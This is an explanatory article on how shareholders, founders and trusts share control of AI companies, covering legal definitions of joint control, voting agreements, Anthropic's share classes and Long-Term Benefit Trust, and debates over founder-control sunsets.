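# How shareholders share control of AI companies, and how long the arrangements last

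## Shares, boards and the meaning of joint control

Control of a company is the power to make its decisions, such as who runs it, how it spends its money and whether it merges with another company. A founder who owns every share has that power alone. Companies that build advanced AI rarely have a single owner, because training large models is expensive and the money comes from many sources. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, control is divided among seven founders, a trust with special rights, cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and many public investors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, it is divided among a nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, other investors and staff. Both companies divide control through contracts and through shares with different powers.

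People sometimes call the result "joint control", but few AI developers fit well with the precise meaning the phrase has in accounting and in competition law. This is because of how shareholders control any company.

### From shareholders to the chief executive

A share is a unit of ownership. It usually carries a vote and an economic right, meaning a claim on part of any dividend and on part of the proceeds if the owners sell the company or close it down. Shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day.

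A few decisions need the shareholders' approval. At Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both incorporated in the US state of Delaware, these include mergers, the sale of nearly all the company's assets and most changes to its founding document. The board normally has to approve such a step first, so shareholders can refuse a merger but usually cannot start one.

Whoever chooses most of the directors thus holds most of the power, though indirectly. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, rely on this. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual bargain, in which investors receive board seats and "preferred" shares. These shares carry extra privileges and often a better payout than ordinary ("common") shares. Together the venture firms often hold most of the votes, and through the board they can then hire and fire senior managers, approve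 budgets and steer decisions such as whether to sell the company. Founders can end up with very little. At the startup NetScaler, the venture firm Sequoia eventually secured 60% of the shares, and the founder finished with 3%.

Directors may have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to make the dismissal last. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and no investor had the votes to remove them. But nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Microsoft and the venture investors pressed for Altman's return. Within five days Altman was chief executive again and most of the old board had gone. The board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive had not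 changed, but the directors gave way because employees and investors could withdraw the company's staff and money.

### How owning and controlling come apart

If every share carried one vote and the same economic rights, control would follow ownership fairly closely. Companies can separate the two by issuing several classes of shares. One class might carry ten votes a share and another none, or one class might have the sole right to elect certain directors.

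A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, creates its classes of shares. The founders file it with the state, and it binds every shareholder, including those who buy in years later. A shareholder agreement is a contract among some or all of the shareholders, and often the company too. It typically covers how the signatories will vote, who gets a board seat and when anyone may sell. It binds only those who sign. If a signatory sells to an outsider, the buyer is not automatically bound, so these agreements commonly require the seller to make the buyer sign as well. But the parties can usually keep the terms private and change them without a vote of all the shareholders.

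Anthropic shows how far a charter can pull votes and money apart. It has five classes of common stock, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out:

- Class A, which the public can buy, has one vote a share and ordinary economic rights.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It elects a majority of the board and carries no economic rights.
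- Class F is a single share that gives the seven founders, as a group, 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. It has no economic rights either.
- Class E, for employees other than the founders, votes on limited matters and has no economic rights.
- Class N, mainly for strategic investors (investors that also supply, buy from or compete with the company), has almost no votes.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder owns about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the listing, or roughly 22% for all seven. Those shares alone would give the founders about 11% of the total vote on general matters. The Class F share raises that to about 61%, provided the founders all vote the same way. Amazon and Google, by contrast, invested in Anthropic through notes that could convert into non-voting shares, as the law firm Clifford Chance told Britain's competition authority.

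Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This balancing can cost shareholders money, and Anthropic warned investors before the listing that it might delay or give up commercial opportunities for the sake of its mission.

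The PBC form changes what directors may weigh, but it doesn't determine who picks them. Shareholders who care only about returns can still elect directors who will favor returns whenever the balance is arguable. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the PBC form as the company's first step and the Trust as its main innovation. They were Anthropic's outside counsel on the design, so theirs is an insider's account, but the order makes sense because a duty to consider the public is worth more when someone other than the investors appoints the directors who owe it.

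### Two formal definitions

Accountants and competition officials define joint control in nearly the same way. Accountants need the definition to decide how a company's owners should report their stakes, and competition officials need it to decide which deals count as mergers.

The accounting definition is in the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 11 Joint Arrangements*, or IFRS 11 for short. Joint control is an agreed sharing of control that exists only when decisions about the "relevant activities" need "the unanimous consent of the parties sharing control". Relevant activities are the ones that significantly affect the venture's returns. An accountant applies the definition in two steps:

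1. Find out whether all the parties, or some group of them, must act together to direct those activities. If so, that group controls the venture collectively.
2. Check whether each decision needs the consent of every member of the group. Only then is control joint.

Joint control requires unanimous agreement only within the controlling group. Other shareholders can hold stakes and be outvoted without affecting it. The contract does not have to use the word "unanimous". If two partners hold 50% each and their contract requires 51% for a decision, they have implicitly agreed to joint control, because neither can reach 51% alone.

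Under the European Commission's (2008) notice on merger jurisdiction, joint control exists where two or more shareholders can each exercise "decisive influence" over a company. This normally means that each can block the actions that determine the company's strategic commercial behaviour. Because any of them could cause a deadlock, they have to agree before the company can take those actions. Control is joint even if nobody has ever used the power to block. If one of two equal partners has a casting vote, however, that partner usually has sole control, unless the vote is so costly or slow to use that it hardly matters.

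Joint control depends largely on which decisions a shareholder can block. The Commission looks for vetoes over the budget, the business plan, major investments or the appointment of senior management, and one of these can be enough. In markets where technology is central to the business, as it is in AI, a narrower veto over which technology the company uses can also help to establish joint control.

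Almost any serious minority investor asks for a veto over changes to the company's constitution, increases or cuts in its capital, and its sale or closure. The Commission regards these vetoes as ordinary protection for an investment. Under IFRS 11, likewise, a party whose consent is needed only for "protective" matters does not share control. An investor may therefore hold many such vetoes without sharing control in the formal sense.

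The definitions differ on informal arrangements. IFRS 11 requires an enforceable agreement, usually a written contract. The Commission will accept, "very exceptionally", that holders control a company jointly without one, because their interests are so close that they would not vote against each other. Its typical case is a venture in which each parent supplies something vital, such as a technology or local know-how. A shared wish to make money is not enough, so five venture funds do not jointly control a company just because they all hope for a high share price.

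### Three shareholders and four voting rules

Control of a company depends heavily on its voting rule. Suppose A holds 40% of the votes, B holds 35% and C holds 25%, and they have no agreement with one another.

| Votes a decision needs | Who can pass it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Any two of the three | Nobody has joint control |
| At least 65% | A with B, or A with C | A alone can block |
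| At least two-thirds | A with B | A and B have joint control |
| At least 80% | Only all three together | All three have joint control |

Under a simple majority, any pair wins: A and B have 75%, A and C have 65%, and B and C have 60%. A is the largest shareholder, but B and C can outvote it every time. B might side with A on the budget and later be outvoted by A and C on a new chief executive. Alliances can shift from one decision to the next, so no particular pair has to agree. In a similar case in the Commission's notice, three shareholders each own a third of the company and elect a third of the board. They do not have joint control, because any two of them can overrule the third.

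If the threshold is raised to two-thirds, A and B have joint control. A and C together hold only 65%, so A needs B's votes, and B also needs A's. C owns a quarter of the company but has no power over decisions, because its votes are unnecessary when A and B agree and too few to help either when they disagree. IFRS 11 includes an example with the same structure, in which decisions require 75% of the votes and the holders of 50% and 30% have joint control, while the holder of the remaining 20% does not.

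The two definitions give different answers under the 65% rule. A belongs to every winning combination but can choose its partner. The Commission calls this "negative" sole control because A cannot impose a decision alone but is the only shareholder that can block any decision alone, and it does not have to cooperate with any particular shareholder. Under the accounting standard, the power to block is not control, so A does not control the company. Control is not joint either, unless a contract specifies which parties must agree. The Commission's answer seems more informative for someone asking who can block a company's plans.

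These positions are also fragile. Suppose the two-thirds rule applies and B sells two percentage points to C, so that the stakes become 40%, 33% and 27%. A and C together now hold 67%, so A can pass decisions with either partner. B has lost its veto, and joint control has ended even though the voting rule has not changed. A new share issue can have the same effect. The Commission expects that a shareholder's exit can turn joint control into sole control even if no one planned it, and IFRS 11 requires the parties to reassess joint control whenever the facts change.

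Shareholders can also create joint control by contract. Under the simple-majority rule, B and C could agree to vote their 60% as one block, with each holding a veto over how it votes. They would then control the company together, and A could not outvote them, even though it would still be the largest shareholder.

### Sole control and mere influence

Sole control usually means a majority of the votes, but a minority holder can have it too. Its shares may belong to a special class with the right to appoint more than half of the board. A holder with 40% can also win votes reliably if the other shares are widely scattered and many of their owners do not vote. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers, still distinguishes positive sole control, where one holder can make the strategic decisions, from the negative kind that A had under the 65% rule.

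British merger law also covers weaker forms of control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognises three levels of control in its December 2025 guidance. The highest is a controlling interest, generally more than half the votes. The second is *de facto* control, the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority. The lowest is "material influence", the ability to affect policy in a way that matters.

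A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes in a UK company will generally have material influence over it, because that is enough to block the "special resolutions" that some major decisions require. Smaller stakes can also confer material influence when combined with board seats or commercial contracts. *The revolution will be consulted upon beforehand* (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2025) cites a 17.9% stake and one of about 16%. Influence does not require votes, as the CMA found evidence consistent with Microsoft having a high degree of influence over OpenAI without holding any.

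Material influence is much weaker than joint control. Several investors can have it at once, even when a majority owner can overrule them all. It is a threshold for official scrutiny, and a finding of material influence does not mean that anyone needs the investor's consent.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI fit

Neither company fits the strict definition well. At Anthropic, the Trust can elect a majority of the directors, while the founders' share prevails in elections for the remaining seats and in general shareholder votes. The Commission treats the right to appoint more than half of a board as a form of sole control, so the Trust looks like the controller. But the Trust does not set strategy and cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, and the directors it elects owe their duties to the company.

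Anthropic is a "controlled company", which Nasdaq exempts from some of its governance rules, but close readers of its filing differ on the source of that status. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes it to the Trust's power over the board. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), by a lawyer who works on listings, connects it with the founders' special share. The accounting test for control does little to settle the question, because it requires a right or exposure to the company's variable returns, and neither the Trust's share nor the founders' special share carries any economic right.

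The Trust and the founders need each other's support for some decisions. A merger normally requires approval from the board, most of whose members the Trust can choose, and then from the shareholders, among whom the founders hold a majority. Either side can in effect block it. But the Commission lists a veto over the sale of the company among ordinary protections. The board does not need the shareholders' approval for decisions about next year's budget or the next model.

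OpenAI is closer to sole control. Since it reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has held the special stock that carries the right to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft and other investors have important contractual rights, but not the right to choose the board.

Most AI developers give different decisions to different holders. One chooses directors, another prevails in shareholder votes, and a cloud company may have a say over where the models run. This is joint control only in a loose sense, because no single holder decides everything but few decisions require two holders to agree. In the strict sense, holders must agree on the same decision, so they have to bargain or leave the company stuck. The term covers both senses from here on, because both limit what any one holder can do. Where the powers are separate, each holder can act alone within its own area,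 and a disagreement may surface only when the directors one holder elected propose a merger that another holder votes down.

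## Agreements to vote together

In the example of three shareholders, B and C took control from the larger A by agreeing to vote their 60% as one block. Such an agreement is hard to sustain. B may change its mind before the meeting or sell its shares. If B is a person, B may also die and leave the shares to someone who dislikes C. Lawyers have several ways to hold a block together, which differ mainly in how much voting power the members give up.

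### Four ways to pool votes

The simplest voting agreement is a contract in which each member keeps its shares and promises to vote them as the group decides. If a member breaks the promise, the others have to go to court, and the court may not give them what they bargained for.

In the 1940s, three relatives owned the Ringling Bros. circus. Edith Ringling and Aubrey Haley held 315 of the 1,000 shares each, or 63% together, and John Ringling North held the other 370. The two women agreed to vote together and to let their lawyer decide whenever they disagreed. At the 1946 meeting, Haley's side ignored the lawyer's decision. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the contract the next year, but it threw out the votes cast in breach instead of counting them as the contract required. As a result, the two women lost the board majority that the agreement was designed to secure.

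A proxy is permission to vote someone else's shares. Shareholders can normally withdraw a proxy at any time, so a group that wants certainty asks for an irrevocable one. Delaware law allows irrevocable proxies only if the recipient has their own interest to protect. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds irrevocable proxies to vote 4,621,120 shares owned by donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts.

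In a voting trust, shareholders transfer their shares to a trustee, who votes them. In return, the shareholders receive certificates that entitle them to the dividends and sale proceeds. In a holding vehicle, a separate company owns the shares, and its members decide among themselves how it will vote. Under either arrangement, a member can no longer vote differently from the group at the shareholders' meeting, because the trustee or the holding company has the votes.

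| Arrangement | A member disagrees | A member sells | A member dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Can vote the other way and face a lawsuit | The buyer is free unless it signs too | The heirs are bound if the contract covers them |
| Irrevocable proxy | The proxy holder still votes the shares | The buyer may be free if it did not know of the proxy | The proxy usually survives |
| Voting trust | The trustee still votes the shares | The buyer gets a certificate without a vote | The heirs get a certificate without a vote |
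| Holding vehicle | Can be outvoted inside the vehicle | The vehicle's own rules decide | The vehicle's own rules decide |

Outsiders may not notice some of these arrangements. *Misalignment Under the Radar*, a paper for investors, describes nine devices that can give insiders outsized voting power without the usual two classes of common stock. They include side agreements with favored shareholders, irrevocable proxies that employees grant to insiders, and "golden shares", single shares with special powers. Investors often pay less for companies with two classes, so insiders have a reason to reach the same result less visibly.

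### Adding votes together and multiplying them

The founders of Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, chose different voting arrangements. Zhipu's founding group relies on a concert-party agreement, the usual name in China and Hong Kong for a contract to vote the same way. MiniMax has weighted voting rights, so its founders' shares carry more votes than other people's.

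A concert-party agreement combines its members' existing votes. Three founders with 10% each can vote as a single 30% holder, which may be enough to win if the other shares are scattered among many holders. But if the company doubles its share count by selling new shares to outsiders, the group's stake falls to 15%. Members can also leave when the contract expires. Many such agreements name one founder who decides how all the members vote if they cannot agree.

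Weighted voting gives some shares more votes than others. Hong Kong's listing rules allow up to ten votes a share, so a founder with ten-vote shares needs only a little over 9% of the company's shares for a majority if all other shares carry one vote. The holders of weighted shares must normally own at least 10% of the company between them when it lists. Every share has one vote on certain matters, such as changes to the company's constitution and the appointment of independent directors. A holder's extra votes end when that person dies, leaves the board or transfers the shares.

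A concert-party agreement therefore protects less against dilution, while weighted voting is more closely tied to particular people. The arrangement among Anthropic's founders combines features of both. They vote as a group, as in a concert party, but through a share that carries far more voting power than they paid for.

### One share for seven founders

Anthropic added this arrangement late. According to The Legal 500, the first draft of its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, had no special share for founders and left control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A later draft introduced the single Class F share. Founder LLC, whose members are the seven founders, holds it. Anthropic planned to issue the share immediately before the offering, so that the founders' control would already be in the charter when the public bought stock. Founders who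 wait may have more trouble. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare are defending a lawsuit in Delaware because they tried to add such control seven years after listing.

Class F works as follows:

1. Anthropic sets a date for deciding who may vote on a matter and counts the other votes that shareholders can cast on it.
2. The Class F share receives whatever number of votes makes it 50.1% of the total. If there are 1,000 other votes, it gets about 1,004.
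3. The members of Founder LLC vote among themselves, with one vote each, and a majority normally decides how to cast the whole 50.1%.

The second step protects the founders against dilution. If the number of other votes doubles to 2,000, the Class F share gets about 2,008, according to the account of the final prospectus in Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Ordinary supervoting stock doesn't adjust this way. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 have ten votes each while the rest have one, the founder has 100 of 190 votes, or 53%. After the company sells 25 new one-vote shares, the founder has 100 of 215, or 47%, losing the majority.

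The adjustment also matters when partners such as Amazon and Google sell the Class N stock that Anthropic issues to them. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to NDTV Profit. If Amazon or Google sells many shares, there will be more public votes and each existing Class A share will carry a smaller fraction of the total vote, but the founders' 50.1% will stay the same.

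Anthropic says the structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. It also warned that the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer harder, and that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

### Who decides inside Founder LLC

Four of Founder LLC's seven members make a majority. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* concludes that any four founders can decide a shareholder vote, whatever the public and the other three want. Benjamin Mann, whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", has no vote in Founder LLC.

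A founder who loses the internal vote can still vote their own Class A shares against the group. Those shares give each founder only about 1.6% of the company's total votes, so three dissenters together could cast less than 5%.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which describes an early copy of the filing, lists the ways a founder can lose membership: quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or removal for "cause". The Class F share keeps its full weight when this happens. In an ordinary voting agreement the block would shrink as members left, but here the remaining members each control a larger part of the same 50.1%. If the rule remains a majority of those still in the group, the numbers change like this:

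| Founders remaining | Needed for a majority | Can they tie? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes, 3 to 3 |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, 2 to 2 |
| 3 | 2 | No |

If the group shrank to three members, two of them would control a majority of the general vote. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, now need at least two other founders to agree with them, but they would need nobody else if they were two of the last three. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic's shared control with SpaceX, where power is concentrated in Elon Musk. That contrast is fair at the start but gets weaker with every founder who leaves.

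Some decisions need more than a bare majority of the members. If the founders cannot reach the required number, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, provided enough of those have voted. Suppose six remaining founders split evenly over a merger and Class A holders favor it by 55% to 45%. The Class F share's 50.1% of the vote then also splits 55 to 45, and the merger gets 55% of the total. The Class A holders therefore decide in a deadlock. The founders still hold roughly 22% of that class after the listing, but they would vote those shares as individuals who disagree.

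The arrangement starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic takes the share back without payment 450 days later, about 18 months after the number first fell below three. If the share kept its full weight throughout and the usual rule still applied, the last two founders would have to agree, and a sole remaining founder could decide alone. The arrangement has no fixed end date, but it can also end in other ways, including the dissolution of Founder LLC. The draft that The Straits Times describes counted the founders "or their successors", so how long the arrangement lasts may depend on who qualifies as a member once the original seven start to leave.

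### Equal votes and nearly equal stakes

Each founder has one vote, but counting votes by shares instead would make almost no difference today because their holdings are very similar. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering. Afterwards, according to Financial Express' figures, the largest holding was Tom Brown's, at about 240.8 million shares, and the smallest was Dario Amodei's, at about 237.3 million before counting his proxies, a difference of about 1.5%.

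Anthropic's founders may sell or give away shares at different speeds, and all seven have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. Each founder keeps one full vote inside Founder LLC as long as they stay within the limit on selling, so founders with different numbers of shares could later have equal votes.

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Amodei owned about 2% of the company, which would be among the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive at a listing in recent decades. The prospectus gives his stake as 3.6% before the offering and 3.2% after it. Much of the gap is probably because the prospectus calculates percentages of Class A stock only and includes options and shares the founders have not yet received. On either measure, four founders who together own at most about an eighth of the Class A stock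 can outvote everyone else.

### Why a founder might want rivals

Founders have an obvious reason to control a company together if none of them owns enough to control it alone. In *The Balance of Power in Closely Held Corporations* (2000), the economists Morten Bennedsen and Daniel Wolfenzon asked why an owner who could divide shares among buyers in any way might choose to create several large shareholders, none with a majority.

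Their answer starts from the controller's temptation to divert value from the company, for example through an inflated salary or an underpriced sale to another business the controller owns. Diversion is wasteful, so the company loses more than the controller gains. A controller who owns a large part of the company bears more of that loss and diverts less.

Suppose the controller owns a fraction *a* of the company, and taking one dollar from it destroys a further *w* dollars of value. The controller gains 1 and loses *a*(1 + *w*) through its own shares, so it profits as long as *w* is less than (1 − *a*)/*a*. With 51% of the shares, the controller profits from taking a dollar even if this destroys another 96 cents.

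If three holders instead own a third each, no one can act alone, so two of them must form a coalition, which owns 67%. The coalition gains from taking a dollar only if the waste is below 50 cents. Its members are as self-interested as the single controller, but they bear more of the loss because they own more of the company. Investors who foresee this will pay the founder more for their shares.

The division of shares matters because holders can choose their partners. If three holders have stakes of 40%, 35% and 25%, the two smaller ones can form a majority with 60%. They can then take from the holder of the other 40%, whereas the two largest together could take only from the holder of 25%. Bennedsen and Wolfenzon expect the coalition with the smallest winning stake to form. An owner who wants to protect minority investors therefore has to consider the worst coalition that could win.

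The argument depends on four assumptions: shareholders care about money, votes go with economic ownership, coalition members can bargain freely over how to divide the gains, and the company is closely held, so unhappy investors cannot easily sell. The last assumption fit Anthropic better before it listed.

Founder LLC requires a coalition, but Class F separates voting power from financial stake. If we treat the Class A stock as the whole company for simplicity, four founders own about 13% of it. By the same arithmetic, they would gain from taking a dollar for themselves even if doing so wasted almost seven dollars. Requiring all seven founders to agree would lower that limit to about three and a half dollars, still far more waste than an ordinary majority owner would accept. The model therefore gives public investors little reason to be reassured by the founders' coalition. They have to rely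 on other limits, such as the directors' legal duties and the Trust's power over the board.

It also poorly describes what the founders say they want. If they use their control to delay a profitable AI system because they think it is dangerous, the delay would count in the economic model much like an inflated salary, because the founders get something they value and the other shareholders pay most of the cost. The calculation leaves out people outside the company, who might benefit from the delay.

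### How long founders should keep control

A sunset ends a special voting right after a date or when a stated event occurs. Class F has only event-based sunsets. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi, a commentator on AI, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and at least until well after the point when Anthropic itself expects AI to have transformed the world.

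Legal scholars have argued for years about whether such open-ended control is wise. The best-known case against it is *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), by Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel. They accept that a founder may be the best person to lead a company when it lists, but argue that this advantage tends to shrink as the founder ages and the market changes. The disadvantages tend to grow, particularly if the founder sells shares but keeps the votes. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties, amid litigation over his mental capacity.

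Bebchuk and Kastiel also argue that founders can't be trusted to give up control at the right time. Suppose ending a founder's control would make a company worth $10 billion more. A founder with 3% of the shares would gain $300 million, but would refuse to give up control if keeping it were worth more than that to them. They therefore propose that special votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them.

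Defenders of lasting control reply that investors often cannot judge a founder's plan until it has worked. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani developed this argument in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder who can lose control during a bad year may avoid projects that take ten years. In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon object more specifically to ending control on a fixed date, because nobody can know when a company lists whether its founder will be past their best in seven years or in twenty. They argue that control should instead end after an event such as the founder leaving or selling most of their shares. Defenders also argue that investors know what they are buying. The Legal 500's commentary advises founders to disclose their control on the prospectus cover and accept that the share price will reflect it.

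Studies of share values give the critics some support. In 2018, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class American companies with similar single-class ones in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*. The dual-class companies tended to be worth more when they listed, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. In 2019, Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely similarly found that young dual-class companies performed at least as well as their peers, but older ones fell behind on valuation, profit margins and innovation.

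In 2018, Commissioner Robert Jackson's office at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, examined more than 150 dual-class companies that had listed over about fifteen years. Seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent special votes traded at a significant discount to those whose special votes were due to expire. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, has asked stock exchanges to require special votes to expire within seven years. For Anthropic, that would mean November 2033 at the latest.

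These comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of special votes from the effect of the kind of founder who insists on them. A founder who agrees to a sunset may be more confident or friendlier to investors in other ways, and the older companies in these samples include many family-controlled media businesses that had different problems. Class F also differs from the stock in these studies because seven people share it, it has no economic value and new shares cannot dilute it. The evidence is probably good enough to expect that the founders' control will reduce the value of Anthropic's public shares if it lasts for decades. It cannot settle whether the control is worth that loss once people who are not shareholders are considered, because share values leave out any harm an AI company does to others or avoids doing.

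Public shareholders will not gain full control even when Class F ends. Class A holders will then decide general matters and elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose, and the employees' Class E shares will expire at the same time. But the Trust will keep its appointment rights if its share is still in place. The board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, as KSL reports, so directors will no longer all be elected at once. Staggered boards like this were once a common defense against hostile takeovers.

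## Rights to appoint and remove directors

A holder who can choose most of a company's directors usually has more power than one who can win every shareholder vote. Shareholders mostly vote on proposals that the board has already approved, while directors can replace the chief executive or stop a product from going on sale. Directors can also act on problems that nobody foresaw when the investors signed their contracts, whereas a veto covers only the decisions it lists. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to choose most of Anthropic's board, and the OpenAI Foundation has that right at OpenAI.

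### Four powers over one seat

Lawyers distinguish between nominating a director, electing one, removing one and filling a vacant seat. One holder often has all four powers, but a charter can divide them.

Whoever nominates decides which names go before the voters. In most listed companies, a committee of the board picks one candidate for each seat, so the election is rarely a contest. Nasdaq normally wants independent directors to make this choice. Anthropic is using its exemption as a controlled company to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*

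Removal rights determine how long an appointer must keep a director it regrets choosing. Under Delaware's default rules, shareholders can remove a director at any time without cause, but if the board is staggered they need cause, such as misconduct. When one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause.

If a director resigns mid-term, the remaining directors can usually choose the successor. If the seat belongs to a particular class of shares, the other directors elected by that class normally choose. An investor with only one director on the board has no other director to make that choice, so it should also ask for the power to fill a vacancy in the seat.

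An investor with the right to appoint a fixed number of directors can lose its majority if the board grows. For example, an investor that appoints three of five directors will have only three of seven if the others can add two seats and fill them. A right to appoint "a majority" avoids this problem. Anthropic's board has grown from five seats to seven since 2023, and the Trust's entitlement has grown from three seats to four.

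### Whom directors answer to

A director owes duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, even if a single shareholder appointed the director. That shareholder cannot give the director orders, and a director who votes to enrich the shareholder at the company's expense risks a lawsuit. In a public benefit corporation, the directors must also weigh the public purpose for themselves.

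The appointer's influence therefore comes from choosing someone whose views it likes and being able to replace that person later. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) define accountability as the power to replace. By their definition, most of Anthropic's directors are accountable to the trustees. The trustees and the directors of the OpenAI Foundation each choose their own successors, so Fried and Reiter call both groups "self-appointed mission guardians". They regard OpenAI's guardians as fully insulated from investors and Anthropic's as only partly insulated, because a large enough majority of stockholders can use the stockholder override to end the Trust's powers.

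Anthropic designed the Trust with a similar view of accountability. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have good reason to put stockholders' finances first. PBC law allows directors to consider the public, but it gives the public none of those three powers. Anthropic therefore gave the powers to elect and remove directors to people with no financial stake. It described the Trust as, in effect, a different kind of stockholder, which would focus on extreme risks and stay out of ordinary commercial strategy.

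### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect their interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows to have a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's, and the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company strikes the balance expected of a public benefit corporation.

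Anthropic put an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first investment documents in 2021. It revised the design over the next two years, and in 2023 it changed its charter to create the Class T stock through which the Trust elects and removes directors. The same deal gave investors one board seat. Since the listing, however, the Trust and the founders have been able to elect the entire board together (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

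Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. According to Morley and colleagues, they have to consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment but need not follow their advice. The trustees can also ask the company for any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the effort would clearly be out of proportion to the benefit.

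The Trust is entitled to advance notice of certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a study of the company's charter by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), says these include transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else. Notice gives the trustees time to persuade the directors they appointed, or to replace them, but does not allow the Trust to block the step.

The trustees would have to take the same indirect route to change the chief executive. In 2023 a spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the Trust could not dismiss any employee, even after gaining its full powers. On a full board of seven, a dismissal needs four votes. If the two Amodeis and the third director not appointed by the Trust voted against it, the Trust's four appointees would all have to vote for it. The trustees could replace a reluctant appointee,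 but that would take time and warn everyone else.

Outsiders have had trouble checking some of this. In early October 2026, shortly before Anthropic filed its prospectus, loops noted that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The Trust seems to have signed the voting agreement, which could limit whom it appoints.

### Who the trustees are

Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the five founding trustees still serving. Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano left within the first year. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined and that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had finished their terms. The former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in July and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs in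 October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*, lists one other current trustee, Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security. The trust now has four trustees and one vacant seat.

The vacancy arose in August 2026, when Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, and she also chairs the board that the Trust is supposed to hold to account. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors. They are barred from owning its stock, but they could still hope for a well-paid job there. Nothing public suggests that this prospect affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, but future trustees now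 know that such a move is possible. A rule against joining the company for a year or two after leaving the Trust would make their independence more credible.

### A majority that came seventeen months late

The Trust's right to appoint directors grew in stages, as time passed and as Anthropic raised money. The Trust was due to gain the right to appoint a majority of the board within four years regardless of funding, but Anthropic raised money fast enough to reach the funding milestones first. In May 2024 Time reported, based partly on the company's incorporation documents, that the Trust would be able to fill two of the five seats that July and three that November, but the appointments took much longer.

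| Date | Event | Seats the Trust could fill | Its appointees in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| July 2024 | The Trust's rights grow | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | The Trust's rights grow | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | A majority | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 |
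| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 4 of 7 | 3 |

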